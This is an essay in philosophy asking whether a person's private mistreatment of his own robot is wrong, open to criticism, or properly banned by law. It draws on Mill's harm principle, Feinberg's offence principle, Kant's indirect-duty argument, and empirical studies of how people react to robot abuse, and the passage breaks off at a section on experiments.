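# Individual Liberty and the Private Mistreatment of Robots

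## What is being asked about the private mistreatment of robots?

Robot ethics, a branch of applied philosophy, covers both what robots may do to people and what people may do to robots. One dispute is about a person who beats, degrades or "tortures" his own robot at home, where nobody sees it. Some think this is his own affair because he hurts nobody. Others think it is still wrong, or dangerous to other people, and some think the law should intervene.

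The idea of the robot as a mistreated servant is very old. *Social Robots and Society* explains that "robot" comes from the Czech *robota*, roughly "forced labor", and that in an early play, robots were artificial humans who worked in a factory and came to want their freedom. There is no good evidence that real robots want anything, but some imitate distress fairly convincingly. According to The Veterinarian's *Vet Ethics*, Pleo, a popular robot pet dinosaur, reacts with apparent hurt and sadness when its owner slaps it.

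In one hypothetical case, a man owns a humanoid robot that flinches and pleads with him to stop when he hits it. One evening, alone at home, he beats it until it no longer moves. Nobody sees or hears him, and no camera is running. He knows that it is a machine, and we will assume for now that it feels nothing.

Each detail removes an easy objection. If the robot belonged to a neighbour, property law would already deal with the damage. If people were watching, they might be upset. If the man were unsure what he was hitting, he would risk hitting a human. Gavaghan and King (2020) point out in *Westworld, ethics and maltreating robots* that somebody who is free to harm robots may one day harm a human he mistakes for one.

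*The morality of abusing a robot* (Bartneck and Keijsers, 2020) lists several incidents that made the news. Vandals in Philadelphia destroyed hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot. A drunk man assaulted a K5 security robot in a Californian parking lot. Boston Dynamics employees kicked the company's four-legged robot Spot on video to show that it could keep its balance. These incidents all happened in public, on film, or to somebody else's machine, so outrage at them is weak evidence about a man who mistreats his own robot at home.

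### Wrong, open to criticism, or illegal

People who argue about this man tend to argue about three questions at once. Did he do something wrong? May other people criticise him for it if, say, he mentions it at work the next day? And may the law forbid it and enforce the ban with police, courts and a penalty?

Whether mistreating a robot in private is wrong, whether others should criticize it, and whether the law should forbid it are separate questions. Someone who breaks a promise to a dying friend does wrong, and people who hear of it may well tell him so, yet hardly anybody wants a law against it. Unlike a rebuke, a law requires officials to find out what happened inside a house and punish someone for it. So a person can hold that the state must leave the robot's owner alone and still think that he behaved badly and that his friends should say so. An act can also be wrong without being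 a stranger's business to criticize.

The liberty argument is that a person may do as he likes to his own robot in private because he harms nobody else. There is a respectable principle behind this as a claim about the law. To show that the treatment isn't morally wrong, the argument needs a further premise, that only harm to others can make an act wrong. One can oppose legal interference with the owner without accepting that premise.

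*Virtue and Vice in our relationship with robots* tests the premise with a case very close to this one. A man beats a lifelike robot dog that cowers and cries out, growing more and more enraged until he "kills" it with a baseball bat. According to the paper, it is hard not to find his conduct reprehensible, even if he owns the robot and bought it for this purpose. The scene includes an onlooker ("You see a man..."), so a defender of the owner could reply that this judgement rests on the onlooker's distress. But if the fault lies in the man's rage and cruelty, it is hard to see how it would disappear if no one were watching. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, offers a nastier example, in which your former partner laughs with glee while beating a robot made to look like you. The Centre holds that the act expresses an attitude that is wrong in itself,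 whether or not it makes anyone behave worse later, but neither example yet gives a reason for a law against such acts.

A legal ban also does not presuppose that the act is wrong in itself. *Should violence against robots be banned?* proposes making it a petty offence, punishable by a reprimand or a fine, to treat life-like robots violently in public. It models the offence on Polish rules against public indecency and drinking in the street. People may be naked at home because the indecency rule exists to spare passers-by. The proposal likewise would not cover private violence. Since it is based on what witnesses feel, it settles nothing about the character of someone who mistreats a robot unseen.

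Research on public attitudes does not always separate these questions. Bartneck and Keijsers used footage from a studio that had filmed a group of men bullying a human actor and then replaced the actor with a computer-generated robot, so both versions showed the same abuse. After excluding people who knew the film or found it unrealistic, the researchers had 127 participants, of whom 59 saw the human victim and 68 saw the robot. Participants rated 14 clips of abuse, and their ratings of moral acceptability did not differ significantly between the two victims.

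That is a striking result, though not finding a difference in a sample of this size doesn't prove that people see none. The answer scale ran from "forbidden" through "unacceptable", "frowned upon" and "discretionary" to "required". This is a sensible way to measure how strong a norm people feel, though it doesn't separate participants who think the kick is wrong but nobody else's business from those who would like to see it punished.

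### The terms of the dispute

A social robot is one designed to interact with people through human-like or animal-like behaviour. Kate Darling, who has argued for legal protection of such robots, counts a robot as social only if it also has a physical body and some autonomy, which excludes chatbots.

Mistreating a robot means doing something to it that would be cruel, violent or degrading if done to a person or an animal. The term describes only the outward act, so people can accept this definition and still disagree about whether the act is wrong. Kicking Boston Dynamics' robot Spot to test its balance counts as mistreatment, because kicking a dog for that reason would be cruel. Many viewers called it abuse, and the company has since added a disclaimer to its videos that the treatment neither irritates nor harms the robot.

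Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, such as pain. Moral status is the standing of a being that can itself be wronged. Many philosophers think moral status depends on sentience, so that a robot without feelings has no claims of its own, and Gavaghan and King stipulate this for the robots they discuss. *Should violence against robots be banned?* describes a competing relational school, represented mainly by the philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel, which holds that moral status grows out of the social relations between people and robots rather than anything inside the machine. On this view, a robot's lack of feeling does not settle whether it has moral status. Those who do base moral status on sentience still face the difficulty of telling from the outside whether a machine feels. The base case assumes that the robot feels nothing, which might not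 be true of a future robot.

Four grounds for limiting a person's liberty come up again and again.

- The harm principle, whose classic defender is John Stuart Mill, allows compulsion of an adult only to prevent harm to others.
- The offence principle adds that preventing serious offence to others can also justify a restriction.
- Paternalism restricts a person's liberty for that person's own good.
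- Legal moralism is the view that the law may forbid an act because it is wrong, even if it harms nobody.

Offence gives no grounds for restriction in the base case. Gavaghan and King, who take the idea from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, read it as protection against unwilling exposure, so disgust at the mere thought that someone is beating a robot would not be enough for them. Harm could be a ground only through the indirect-harm argument, which claims that mistreating robots makes people more likely to harm humans or animals. If that is true, what the man does at home concerns other people, and Mill's own principle might justify restricting it.

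Paternalism and legal moralism, the two remaining grounds, are harder to keep apart than their definitions suggest. The philosopher Danaher argues cautiously for criminalising some uses of sex robots, on the ground that they harm the user's moral character or, alternatively, that they are public wrongs, which concern the community as a whole. Gavaghan and King classify his argument as legal moralism, but a ban that protects a user's character for his own sake looks much like paternalism. A ban is moralism in the strict sense only if the reason for it is that the act itself is bad, regardless of how it affects the user.

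A further claim, the character argument, is that cruelty to a robot is a vice whether or not it harms anybody. This claim need not involve the law. Ordinary people seem to use both this argument and the indirect-harm argument. In *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed 201 participants videos of robots being physically mistreated, ranging from a spider-like machine to a humanoid. Participants low in what the researchers call progressivism tended to judge the character of the abuser, while those high in it thought more about the future. How human the robot looked affected whether people extended moral concern to it.

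*Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025) found something similar. Participants often assessed the technical abilities of a six-legged "spider", but as the robots became more lifelike, they saw the abuse less as a matter of property and more as an ethical problem. The robot in the base case is a humanoid because it is easy to defend mistreating a mechanical spider by saying "It's mine". These findings describe how people react, and a reaction to a robot's looks could be mistaken.

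### How the debate began

Experimenters took up the subject before most moral philosophers did. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) describes how researchers in the mid-2000s repeated parts of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, which had tested whether people would follow instructions to give another person what they believed were dangerous electric shocks. The researchers used an artificial victim, which in one version was a robot. A series of workshops on "agent abuse" led to a special section on the misuse and abuse of interactive technologies in the journal *Interaction Studies* in 2008. Bartneck and Keijsers point out that when a researcher tells participants to destroy a robot, the result may measure obedience rather than any wish to abuse.

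In the same year another journal, *Interacting with Computers*, ran a special issue on the abuse of social agents. In one of its papers, *Sometimes it's hard to be a robot*, the philosopher Blay Whitby of the University of Sussex called for an informed debate before robots became widespread, particularly in homes. He addressed designers above all and asked them three questions. Is it acceptable to treat artefacts, especially human-like ones, in ways that would be morally unacceptable towards humans? If so, how much sexual or violent "abuse" should people allow before they censure the abuser? And is it ethical for designers to try to "design out" abusive behaviour by users?

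None of these questions is about the criminal law. Whitby called for a change to professional codes, which he wanted "as a matter of urgency". His question about how much to "allow" before censure does not separate toleration from criticism, so it is easily taken as a question about prohibition. *Should violence against robots be banned?* counts his paper among proposals to limit the treatment of robots by law, while noting that he meant it as an invitation to discussion. On that paper's account, Whitby wanted limits because violence towards robots could lead to violence towards people, and he relied on the supposed effects of violent video games. This indirect-harm argument depends on evidence about behaviour, and the same paper objects that many studies of video games have found no strong evidence of such an effect.

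In one of two replies in the same issue, Alan Dix distinguished four parties: the person who uses the robot, the robot, human third parties, and the designer. He read Whitby as mostly asking whether what the user does to the robot harms third parties, directly or indirectly, and whether somebody should then prevent it, with the designer's responsibility raised towards the end. In Dix's terms, the base case removes the third parties, and the liberty argument amounts to the claim that without them there is nothing to complain of. An opponent has to show that third parties are eventually affected, that something is wrong with the user himself, or that the robot matters morally.

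Thimbleby (2008), also responding to Whitby, was warier of the whole subject. He wrote that present-day robots are machines and that science fiction leads people to treat them as human, so any ethics of robots mixes fiction with reality. He wanted a rigorous framework for the reasoning first. His warning is fair insofar as much of the pleading robot's effect on people comes from films, but the base case already assumes, as he does, that the robot is only a machine.

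The liberty argument arises most naturally with robot lovers. In *Do You Want a Robot Lover?*, a talk in Vienna, Whitby acknowledged that a listener might want one and might think it "nobody else's business but yours". He replied that widespread use of robots in intimate and caring roles would bring important social changes. That reply concerns the combined effect of many people's choices, and a defender of liberty may fairly ask why one person should be held responsible for it.

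Bartneck and Keijsers reject the argument more briefly. They write that the claim "I can do whatever I desire with a robot" rests on the idea that every act is acceptable as long as nobody gets harmed, and that even the most libertarian societies do not commonly share that attitude. They are probably right about people's attitudes, but that doesn't show that the attitudes are correct, let alone that such societies would be entitled to enforce them against someone in his own home.

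### Where children come in

Critics of the liberty argument often answer it with a comparison to children. The comparison can mean four different things, and each supports a different conclusion.

Adults sometimes limit a child's liberty to mistreat robots. Parents may stop a small boy from kicking a robot dog, perhaps because they share the worry in Science Focus' *Robots are already with us* that a child who grows up doing this might find it easier to kick a real dog. *Should violence against robots be banned?* similarly extends Whitby's reasoning to suggest that children who go on abusing robots could become violent towards other people. Because this restriction applies to someone who is still growing up, extending it to adults requires a separate argument.

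In other comparisons the child is a victim. Liberal societies forbid parents to beat a child savagely in private, so privacy alone can't protect an act. But the child suffers, and by assumption the robot does not. The likeness can still feel strong. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, participants who watched people torment a four-legged robot often compared it to a defenceless animal or child.

A child may also witness the mistreatment. Gavaghan and King think there might be a case for banning the mistreatment of humanlike robots in public, or wherever children or other people whom it would probably distress would see it. That concern applies in the home if the owner's daughter is watching, but not in the base case, where nobody else sees what the owner does.

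Finally, the robot may depict a child. Danaher's argument covers robotic acts of child sexual abuse, in which a machine stands in for a child and no actual child need be present. As in the base case, the user is an adult, and there may be no witness and no sentient victim. This case differs in what the robot represents and what the user wants from it.

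## What does the principle of individual liberty protect, and does it cover one's own robot?

The best-known defence of leaving the robot's owner alone is the harm principle, which John Stuart Mill set out in *On Liberty* (1859). Under it, society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others. It may not use force for the adult's own good, "either physical or moral", or because others think a different choice would be wiser or more right. Mill excluded children because they still need others to take care of them.

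### Compulsion and persuasion

Mill counted "the moral coercion of public opinion" as compulsion, along with legal penalties, and thought it could be harder to escape than a bad law because it reaches further into everyday life. If the neighbours find out about the beaten robot and try to make its owner's life miserable until he stops, they are doing what Mill opposed, even if no official gets involved.

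They may still reason with the man, plead with him and try to persuade him. In the fourth chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill adds that people may think badly of someone for faults that harm only himself, avoid his company, and warn their friends if his example is likely to harm them. He even wished that politeness did not so often stop people from pointing out each other's faults. But they may not do any of this to punish him.

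So a colleague who hears the story at work may call it disgusting and stop having lunch with him, but ten colleagues who agree not to speak to him until he gets rid of the robot have gone too far. The difference is mostly their intent, since he may end up eating alone in both cases. Mill admitted that a person can suffer "very severe penalties" even when nobody is trying to punish him.

### What counts as a person's own affair

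The protected sphere covers conduct that affects only the person acting, or that affects others only with their free and informed consent. Mill meant direct effects, since he knew that almost anything a person does eventually affects others. He included thought and feeling, tastes and pursuits, and the freedom to join with others for harmless purposes. Beating a robot would come under tastes and pursuits, where people are free to do as they like even if everyone else thinks their conduct "foolish, perverse, or wrong".

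Remote effects can take an act out of the sphere of liberty, but only when the damage, or the risk of it, is definite. Mill would punish a policeman for being drunk on duty, though he would punish nobody simply for being drunk. In the fifth chapter of *On Liberty*, he gives an example closer to the robot's owner, that of a man already convicted of violence while drunk. The law may place such a man under a special restriction and penalise him for getting drunk again.

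A similar rule could apply to robots. If a man had worked himself into a rage by abusing his robot and then attacked somebody, a court could forbid him to abuse a robot again without forbidding anyone else. We would need evidence about behaviour to know whether the practice is risky for people in general. Mill was suspicious of loose appeals to risk, because people can claim that almost any freedom makes some crime easier.

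Harm to others can justify interference, but society must still ask whether interfering would do more good than leaving things alone. Mill pointed out that whoever wins a competitive examination disappoints the losers, yet nobody thinks the law should step in.

### How well Mill's reasons fit the robot's owner

Part of Mill's case is that an ordinary person knows his own feelings and circumstances far better than anybody else does, and cares more about how his life goes. Society has to act on general presumptions, which may be false, or true of most people but not of him. This is a good reply to someone who wants to stop the man for his own good, perhaps because a gentler hobby would make him happier, but not to someone who thinks he is being cruel or is a danger to his girlfriend. That critic doesn't claim to know the man's interests better than he does.

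Mill also valued individuality. He thought people need room to choose how they live, and that a society loses something when it pushes everyone to live the same way. This freedom is not supposed to depend on each use of it being worthwhile, since somebody would then have to decide which uses are. It's hard to see what would be lost if this man couldn't beat a humanoid until it stopped moving, but a performance artist rehearsing at home might do exactly the same thing to the same machine.

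Mill thought the strongest argument against public interference in purely personal conduct was that majorities judge such conduct badly. When the public does interfere, he wrote, "the odds are that it interferes wrongly, and in the wrong place". Voters judge their own interests on questions that affect everyone, but on purely personal conduct they judge what is good for somebody else, and often consult only their own distaste. Mill's examples include a mostly Muslim country that bans pork for everyone, and the Puritans, who tried to suppress music, dancing and the theatre, along with nearly all private amusements. Supporters of these bans sincerely felt disgust or thought the conduct sinful.

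This applies fairly well to robots. Participants in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* treated abuse as more of an ethical matter the more lifelike the robot looked, and there is no reason to think that the lifelike robots could suffer more. If people's disapproval depends on a robot's appearance, it's a poor basis for a law about what someone does at home. But the argument assumes that the conduct affects only the owner. A neighbour who believes that men who beat robots go on to beat people will answer that his own interests are at stake.

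A passage in the same chapter of *On Liberty* complicates the owner's case. Mill separates faults that harm only the person who has them, such as rashness or living beyond one's means, from moral vices. He counts "cruelty of disposition" among the vices, along with malice and the love of domineering over others, and he allows disapproval of such dispositions to rise to abhorrence. An owner who enjoys making a humanoid plead with him seems to show a moral vice rather than a fault that harms only himself.

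A defender could reply that Mill condemns these dispositions because they lead people to injure others, so he did not have in mind cruelty directed only at machines. That reading is possible, though it isn't obvious that a man's cruel disposition changes when he directs it only at a machine. On either reading, the police should not intervene, because Mill reserves punishment for injurious acts and allows only disapproval of the dispositions behind them.

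### The liberty argument, premise by premise

The liberty argument applies this principle to the man and his robot. Spelled out, it goes roughly like this:

1. Society may compel an adult only to prevent harm or serious offence to others, and whoever wants to compel him has to show that there is such harm or offence.
2. The robot belongs to the man, so he damages nobody else's property.
3. He mistreats it at home, unseen and unrecorded, so nobody has to witness it.
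4. The robot feels nothing, and no person or animal comes to harm because of what he does to it.
5. Therefore nobody may compel him to stop.

The burden of proof comes from the view that restricting people is bad in itself and needs justification. Mill wrote that all restraint, considered simply as restraint, is an evil. Joel Feinberg, who did most to develop Mill's principle, likewise began from a "general presumption in favor of liberty", as Simester and von Hirsch (2002) note in *Rethinking the Offense Principle*. Under this presumption, the man stays free to beat his robot if the evidence that robot-beating leads to violence is poor or mixed. Someone who would restrict him as a precaution could reject the argument at this point without disputing any facts about robots.

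Ownership explains why nobody else loses money when a person damages their own robot, but it explains little else, and privacy doesn't explain much either. In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, a 1973 chapter, Feinberg describes John Doe, who is intelligent and sensitive but loves to see living things suffer. Doe tortures a dog in his rented room every night until his landlady finds out and is so shocked that she is hospitalized. He regrets having harmed a human being, so he buys a five-hundred-acre ranch, moves into a house in the middle of it, and spends his evenings there torturing his own animals to death.

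Doe owns his animals just as the man owns his robot, and he acts in even greater privacy. Feinberg considers three responses. The first is that Doe is merely destroying his own property, which is nobody else's concern. The second is that his conduct is plainly immoral although it harms no other person, so the law needs legal moralism as well as the harm principle. The third, which Feinberg finds most inviting, is that the harm principle protects the animals too. He suggests recognising that animals have one supreme interest, which is to be free from cruelly or wantonly inflicted pain.

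So Doe's ownership and privacy don't protect him, because his animals are victims. If they were robots that feel nothing, Feinberg's preferred reason for stopping him would no longer apply.

The liberty argument therefore depends on there being no victim. It could fail if some future robot can feel, or if the beating makes the man more dangerous to other people. Someone might also object that the worst thing about Doe was always his delight in suffering, and that he could take the same delight in a convincing imitation. Anyone who wants a law against robot-beating for that reason is arguing from legal moralism.

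Privacy matters, even though it can't excuse Doe. Feinberg points out that to deter private immorality with the threat of punishment, the authorities must be able to look into "hidden chambers and locked rooms". He thought this intrusion far too great when the conduct harms nobody. Most people would probably accept a search warrant to stop Doe. Enforcing any rule against private conduct intrudes on privacy, and whether the intrusion is justified depends on the conduct.

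### Borrowed, seen from the street, streamed

Suppose first that the man has borrowed the robot from a neighbour instead of owning it. If he breaks it, he has harmed her, and property law deals with that. He may have wronged her even if he returns it in working order. Simester and von Hirsch give the example of a thief who takes a worthless old shirt that its owner has forgotten about. The owner will never miss the shirt, but the thief has still wronged him. However, the neighbour could make the same complaint about a borrowed lawnmower, so her complaint doesn't support a rule against cruelty.

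Suppose a man beats his own robot with the curtains open, and people walking past see him. The offence principle then becomes relevant, and Mill left room for it. In the fifth chapter of *On Liberty*, he wrote that the law ought not to forbid some acts because they injure only the person who does them, but that it may prohibit doing them in public, where they violate good manners and become an offence against others. He had decency in mind, and he added that the objection to publicity is equally strong for many acts that nobody thinks wrong in themselves. Sex between a married couple is an obvious example.

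Mill said very little about when offence is serious enough to justify a ban. Feinberg worked out tests for this in *Offense to Others* (1985). As Simester and von Hirsch summarise them, legislators should consider how strongly and how widely people feel the affront, and how easily they could avoid it. Legislators should weigh these factors against how important the conduct is to the person who wants to do it, whether he could do it at another time or place, and whether it has any wider usefulness. Free expression counts as useful. They should ban the conduct only if the balance strongly favours a ban.

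People on the pavement can't easily avoid seeing through a lit window, and beating a robot is unlikely to be central to anybody's way of life. But the man can carry on out of sight if he closes the curtains, so Feinberg's tests might justify making him close them but don't justify making him stop.

Streaming the beating gives him a much larger audience than an open window would, but most viewers have chosen to watch. Simester and von Hirsch explain that, on Feinberg's tests, pornography causes less serious offence if people have to go to an adult cinema to see it. A channel that viewers must look for is similar. Offence becomes a stronger ground for restricting the stream if the video reaches people who did not choose to see it.

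Money complicates the case further. Mill thought that people must be free to advise others to do whatever those others are free to do, but he was unsure about someone who makes a living by encouraging conduct that society considers bad. He declined to decide whether the law may punish the keeper of a gambling house while leaving the gamblers alone. A streamer who lives on subscriptions and urges his viewers to beat their own robots would raise the same difficulty. The robot itself gains no claim against him in any of these variations.

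### Upset at what nobody sees

In the base case, nobody else sees the mistreatment, either in person or online. People may still be upset to learn that such things happen, but Mill gave this kind of complaint little weight. He wrote in *On Liberty* that there is "no parity" between a person's feeling for his own opinion and the feeling of someone offended by it, any more than between a thief's desire to take a purse and the owner's desire to keep it. He applied the same reasoning to tastes.

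Feinberg was less absolute. Conduct behind closed doors is very easy to avoid, which weighs heavily against a ban under his tests. Yet, as Simester and von Hirsch point out, he admitted that the law could in principle prohibit private conduct if enough people were upset by "the very thought" of it. He also held that their feelings need not be reasonable. In theory, then, a society that loathed robot-beating intensely enough could ban it even at home.

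In practice, Feinberg made this hard to reach. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Questions on Feinberg, Offense to Others* (2023) quotes a dilemma he posed to anyone who would punish unwitnessed, harmless acts. Such a person relies either on the offence principle or, tacitly, on legal moralism. Those who rely on offence have to show that nearly everyone finds the bare thought of the act intensely distressing, although anyone can think about something else. If they reply that the amount of distress is irrelevant because the act is vile, they have abandoned the offence principle for legal moralism, and should openly defend using the law to enforce morality.

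Simester and von Hirsch would rule out offence at the bare knowledge of private conduct, which Feinberg left possible. On their view, nobody acts offensively merely because others dislike what he does. In their example, a man wears a garish Day-Glo orange tie. It may get on your nerves, but he has no general duty to spare your taste, so you need some further reason to say that he has wronged you. There might be one if he wore it to the birthday party of a host who hates that colour. They also hold that conduct is offensive only if it has an audience, so exhibitionism, for instance, cannot happen unwitnessed. This seems to explain better than Feinberg's account why bare knowledge should count for so little. If it counted for more, a man's freedom in his own home would depend on how vividly his neighbours imagined what he did there.

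The hardest version of the case involves a robot that looks like a real person. Sparrow (2020), in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, asks the reader to imagine that a former partner builds a robot that looks like the reader and sexually assaults it. He finds it hard not to think that this would be wrong, even if the reader never found out. The ADM+S Centre gives a similar example, in which a former partner beats such a robot with glee.

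Sparrow argues that the act must be wrong for some reason other than that it would upset the person whose face the robot has. If nothing were independently wrong with what her former partner does, it would be unclear why it should upset her so much. Her distress also gives others a reason to criticise him only if treating the robot that way is already wrong. It may be good evidence that she has a complaint, but it can't be the whole of the complaint.

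He is probably right about criticism, for the same reason that disliking an orange tie doesn't put its wearer in the wrong. But his claim about why people get upset is a bit hasty, because the woman might be frightened. If she learns that a man who once lived with her now spends his evenings beating a copy of her, she may think he would like to do the same to her. If there is a definite risk that the man will attack her, Mill's principle already allows somebody to step in.

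Fear aside, the complaint seems to be about degradation. Simester and von Hirsch hold that people have a claim against intentionally demeaning treatment, and that an insult can be offensive even if its target laughs it off. But their account also requires an audience, and mistreating a robot in a locked room has none. Sparrow believes the act wrongs the woman even though she never hears of it. If so, it wrongs her without offending her or setting back her life in any way she could notice. Such a wrong may exist, but it is an uncomfortable basis for a criminal law.

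The man still owns the robot, nobody sees him, and the machine still feels nothing, but unlike the other changes, the face also means that a particular person can say that this is about her. A defender of liberty could grant that she has a complaint without changing their view of the base case, since that robot has nobody's face.

### A ban for public places only

The petty offence that Kamil Mamak proposes in *Should violence against robots be banned?* depends on the same difference between the street and the home. He models it on a Polish indecency rule, which carries penalties ranging from a reprimand to detention, including a fine of up to 1,500 złoty. A neighbouring article covers indecent words and pictures in public places. Mamak argues that, for consistency, a law that protects passers-by from indecency should also protect them from violence against robots, provided that the public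 perceives it in a similar way.

In 1992 the Polish Supreme Court described an indecent act as one that people should not have to expect in the circumstances and that causes widespread disgust, anger and indignation. On this description, the offence depends on where the act takes place and how people respond to it. That suits Mamak, who wants a rule that doesn't require deciding whether robots matter morally.

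His draft reads, "Whoever publicly treats life-like robots violently shall be subject to punishment." He chose "life-like" because anybody can see whether a robot resembles a person or an animal. Kate Darling's category of social robots depends instead on what a robot is for, which a passer-by often can't see. The rule would not protect a sophisticated robot shaped like a stone or a loaf of bread. It would apply only to intentional violence and would exempt artistic performances, and offenders would get neither a criminal record nor a prison sentence. It would not cover violence shown on a public screen or done in virtual spaces, so the streamer would not be punished.

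The argument then depends on whether people see a beaten robot as they see public indecency. Mamak cites psychological research which found that people can empathise with robots' "pain", and an analysis of tweets about hitchBOT, which found that the people tweeting seemed to regard the vandals as morally corrupt. He also cites a survey in which online users mostly opposed rights for robots and AI systems but supported protecting them from cruelty. He gives no sample sizes or effect sizes for these studies, and he says more research is necessary before legislators decide anything.

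The evidence also fits Mamak's proposal only loosely. People who tweet about the destruction of a lovable hitchhiking robot are not a sample of passers-by. If people really want a right against cruel treatment, it would presumably apply at home as well as in the street, which Mamak doesn't want. His argument depends on how distressing people find a beaten robot compared with a naked man or somebody drinking on a bench, and he offers no such comparison. Bartneck and Keijsers' study of human and robot victims doesn't provide one either, because their participants rated how acceptable the abuse was, not how unpleasant they found the clips.

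An obvious objection is that people who are distressed by the mistreatment of robots are making a mistake. If robots can't suffer, it seems better to teach people this than to punish whoever upsets them. Mamak replies that the law should take people as they are, and that people may still empathize with robots even when they fully understand what robots are. He cites a study by Lima and colleagues, in which people attributed no mental states to automated agents but still assigned them responsibility and punishment. The study supports his claim less than it appears to, because it concerns blame rather than empathy. Someone can want to punish a robot he believes is mindless and still feel nothing when another person kicks it.

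He may still be right that the reaction doesn't go away, since people cry at films while knowing that the actors are fine. But even if the feeling persists after correction, the person who causes it hasn't necessarily done anything wrong. Simester and von Hirsch stress this point because punishment expresses blame. They imagine an Alabama where convention still forbids people of different races to touch in public. An interracial couple holding hands in the park would upset many people there, but the couple would have done nothing offensive.

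Mamak therefore needs a reason other than distress for saying that people on the street are entitled not to see a robot beaten. One possible reason is that a man in a public rage frightens people no matter what he is hitting. That would be a sensible ground for a rule, but the rule would apply equally to a man smashing a vending machine.

Mamak also answers the worry that the criminal law is already too large, saying that anyone who rejects his ban on this ground should reject the ban on public indecency too. Some liberals might happily reject both. Others could point out that people put up with plenty of unpleasant things in public, and Mamak himself mentions that the law doesn't widely forbid spitting and screaming. He singles out robots because violence against them is new and may become more of a problem as they become more lifelike. That is a reason to discuss it early, but it doesn't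 show that consistency requires a ban. In *Robotics, AI and Criminal Law*, Mamak (2024) again finds a reason to protect robots, beyond the fact that they are somebody's property, in how people experience them.

A ban on public violence against robots might also change how people feel about what goes on in private. *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense* (Simpson, 2018) argues that regulating offence can make people quicker to take it. Mamak similarly thinks that his own rule, which protects robots in public, might lead people to see them as morally significant, and he acknowledges that opponents could use this against him. If he is right, people would also become more upset about the man behind his closed curtains. Their distress would carry at least a little weight on Feinberg's tests, so a rule meant to leave the home alone could gradually strengthen the case for interfering there. Simester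 and von Hirsch would give that distress no weight, because there would still be nobody watching him.

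## Does mistreating robots make people more likely to harm others?

In the base case, the harm principle allows only one objection, the indirect-harm argument. The claim that beating a robot makes a man more likely to hit his girlfriend, for example, is causal, so it needs evidence that beating robots changes how people behave.

### From Kant's dog to the robot

The eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant made a similar claim about animals. He thought people have direct duties only to rational beings, and therefore none to dogs, which aren't rational. Yet he thought that a man who shoots his dog because it can no longer work does something inhuman. He thought the man stifles feelings he needs to treat people well, and wrote that "he who is cruel to animals becomes hard also in his dealings with men".

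In *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, the philosopher Tobias Flattery states this argument as a set of premises, then substitutes robots for animals. He calls a robot "sentient-like" if it looks and behaves like a being that can feel.

1. If people regularly treat sentient-like robots badly, they become more likely to treat humans badly.
2. People ought to avoid doing things that make them more likely to treat humans badly.
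3. So people ought to avoid treating sentient-like robots badly.

The first premise is empirical, and the argument depends on it. It concerns regular mistreatment, so it hardly applies to a man who beats his robot once. The second premise is moral, and Flattery assumes it without argument, as a duty that other considerations can outweigh. Even if both premises are true, the conclusion is about how people ought to behave, and justifying a law would require a further argument.

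Kate Darling made the best-known argument for extending concern about cruelty from animals to robots. She takes Kant's point to be that people who treat animals inhumanely become inhumane, and says that this "logically extends" to robotic companions. In support, she cites abuse-reporting laws in many American states, which recognise that cruelty to animals and cruelty to children often occur together. But Kant's point extends to robots only if mistreating robots affects people the way mistreating animals does, which is a question of psychology, not logic.

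David Levy, who writes about relations between people and robots, worries instead about the example people set. If they scream at a robot or hit it, those around them, especially children, may conclude that it is all right to treat humans the same way. He doesn't think the comparison with animals shows that robots deserve rights, because animals suffer and robots don't.

In recent research on onlookers, Taeshik Gong of Hanyang University and his team showed people videos of customers mistreating service robots. According to Times Higher Education's *Revealing Psychological Pathways Shaping Behavior of Customer Witnessing Robot Mistreatment*, they found that watching can make incivility seem normal, but can also arouse empathy and lead people to behave better. Gong told Robotics and Automation News (2025) that if mistreating robots becomes normal, this "may spill over" into how customers treat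 human staff, though he offered that as a possibility rather than a result.

Levy's and Gong's worries both depend on somebody watching. In the base case the man is alone and unrecorded, so he sets no example to anyone. The relevant concern is then Kant's original one, that cruelty changes the person who practises it.

### Does it matter that he knows it is a machine?

The philosopher Paula Sweeney doubts that mistreating a robot makes its owner more likely to harm others. A man who kicks a dog believes that it yelps because it hurts, so if he keeps kicking it, he gets used to causing pain. The robot's owner believes that the robot feels no pain, so perhaps he only gets used to breaking a machine.

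Sweeney compares social robots to fictional characters. On her view, which she calls fictional dualism, people imagine that a robot has a mental life and respond to that, as they do with a character in a film. People may leave the cinema in tears and be laughing about it a few minutes later, and their distress at seeing a robot beaten can be just as real and just as brief.

Flattery replies that people's moral reactions don't depend much on what they believe. Darling gave groups of workshop participants robot dinosaurs called Pleos to play with for about forty-five minutes. When she then told each group to punish its Pleo, they were all reluctant. When she told them to destroy it, they all refused, though they knew it couldn't feel. Similarly, a researcher quoted in Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* says that people feel guiltier about mistreating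 a robot if it can simulate distress.

According to Flattery, the danger lies in repeatedly overriding this reaction. People don't have time to deliberate about every encounter, so they rely on a quick aversion to signs of pain to keep them from hurting each other. A man who overrides it every night with a robot may weaken the same aversion that keeps him from hurting his girlfriend.

He has good evidence for the first half of this claim, that people react to robots they know are machines. But the Pleo workshop doesn't show whether the reaction wears off with practice, or whether someone who stops flinching at robots also stops flinching at people. People can become hardened to one kind of thing while staying sensitive to another. Medical students get used to cutting up dead bodies, and we don't expect this to make them rougher with living patients.

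What the owner imagines might matter too. In earlier work, Sparrow suggested that an act against a robot can encourage the same act against a person only if it represents that act. If so, a man who pictures his former wife while he hits the machine is more worrying than one who is testing its joints. Flattery thinks this adds little. If people react to a robot's cries without thinking of a human, the suggestion is false. If they think of one automatically, nearly all robot-beating meets Sparrow's condition anyway. That seems too quick to me as an account of behaviour, since what a man imagines could affect whether he becomes violent without affecting how he reacts to a cry.

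### Experiments with chatbots, game partners and voice assistants

Flattery knew of no study showing that mistreating robots causes people to mistreat humans. Several experiments have since looked for effects that carry over from machines to people, but they measured emails, attitudes and moves in a game, not violence.

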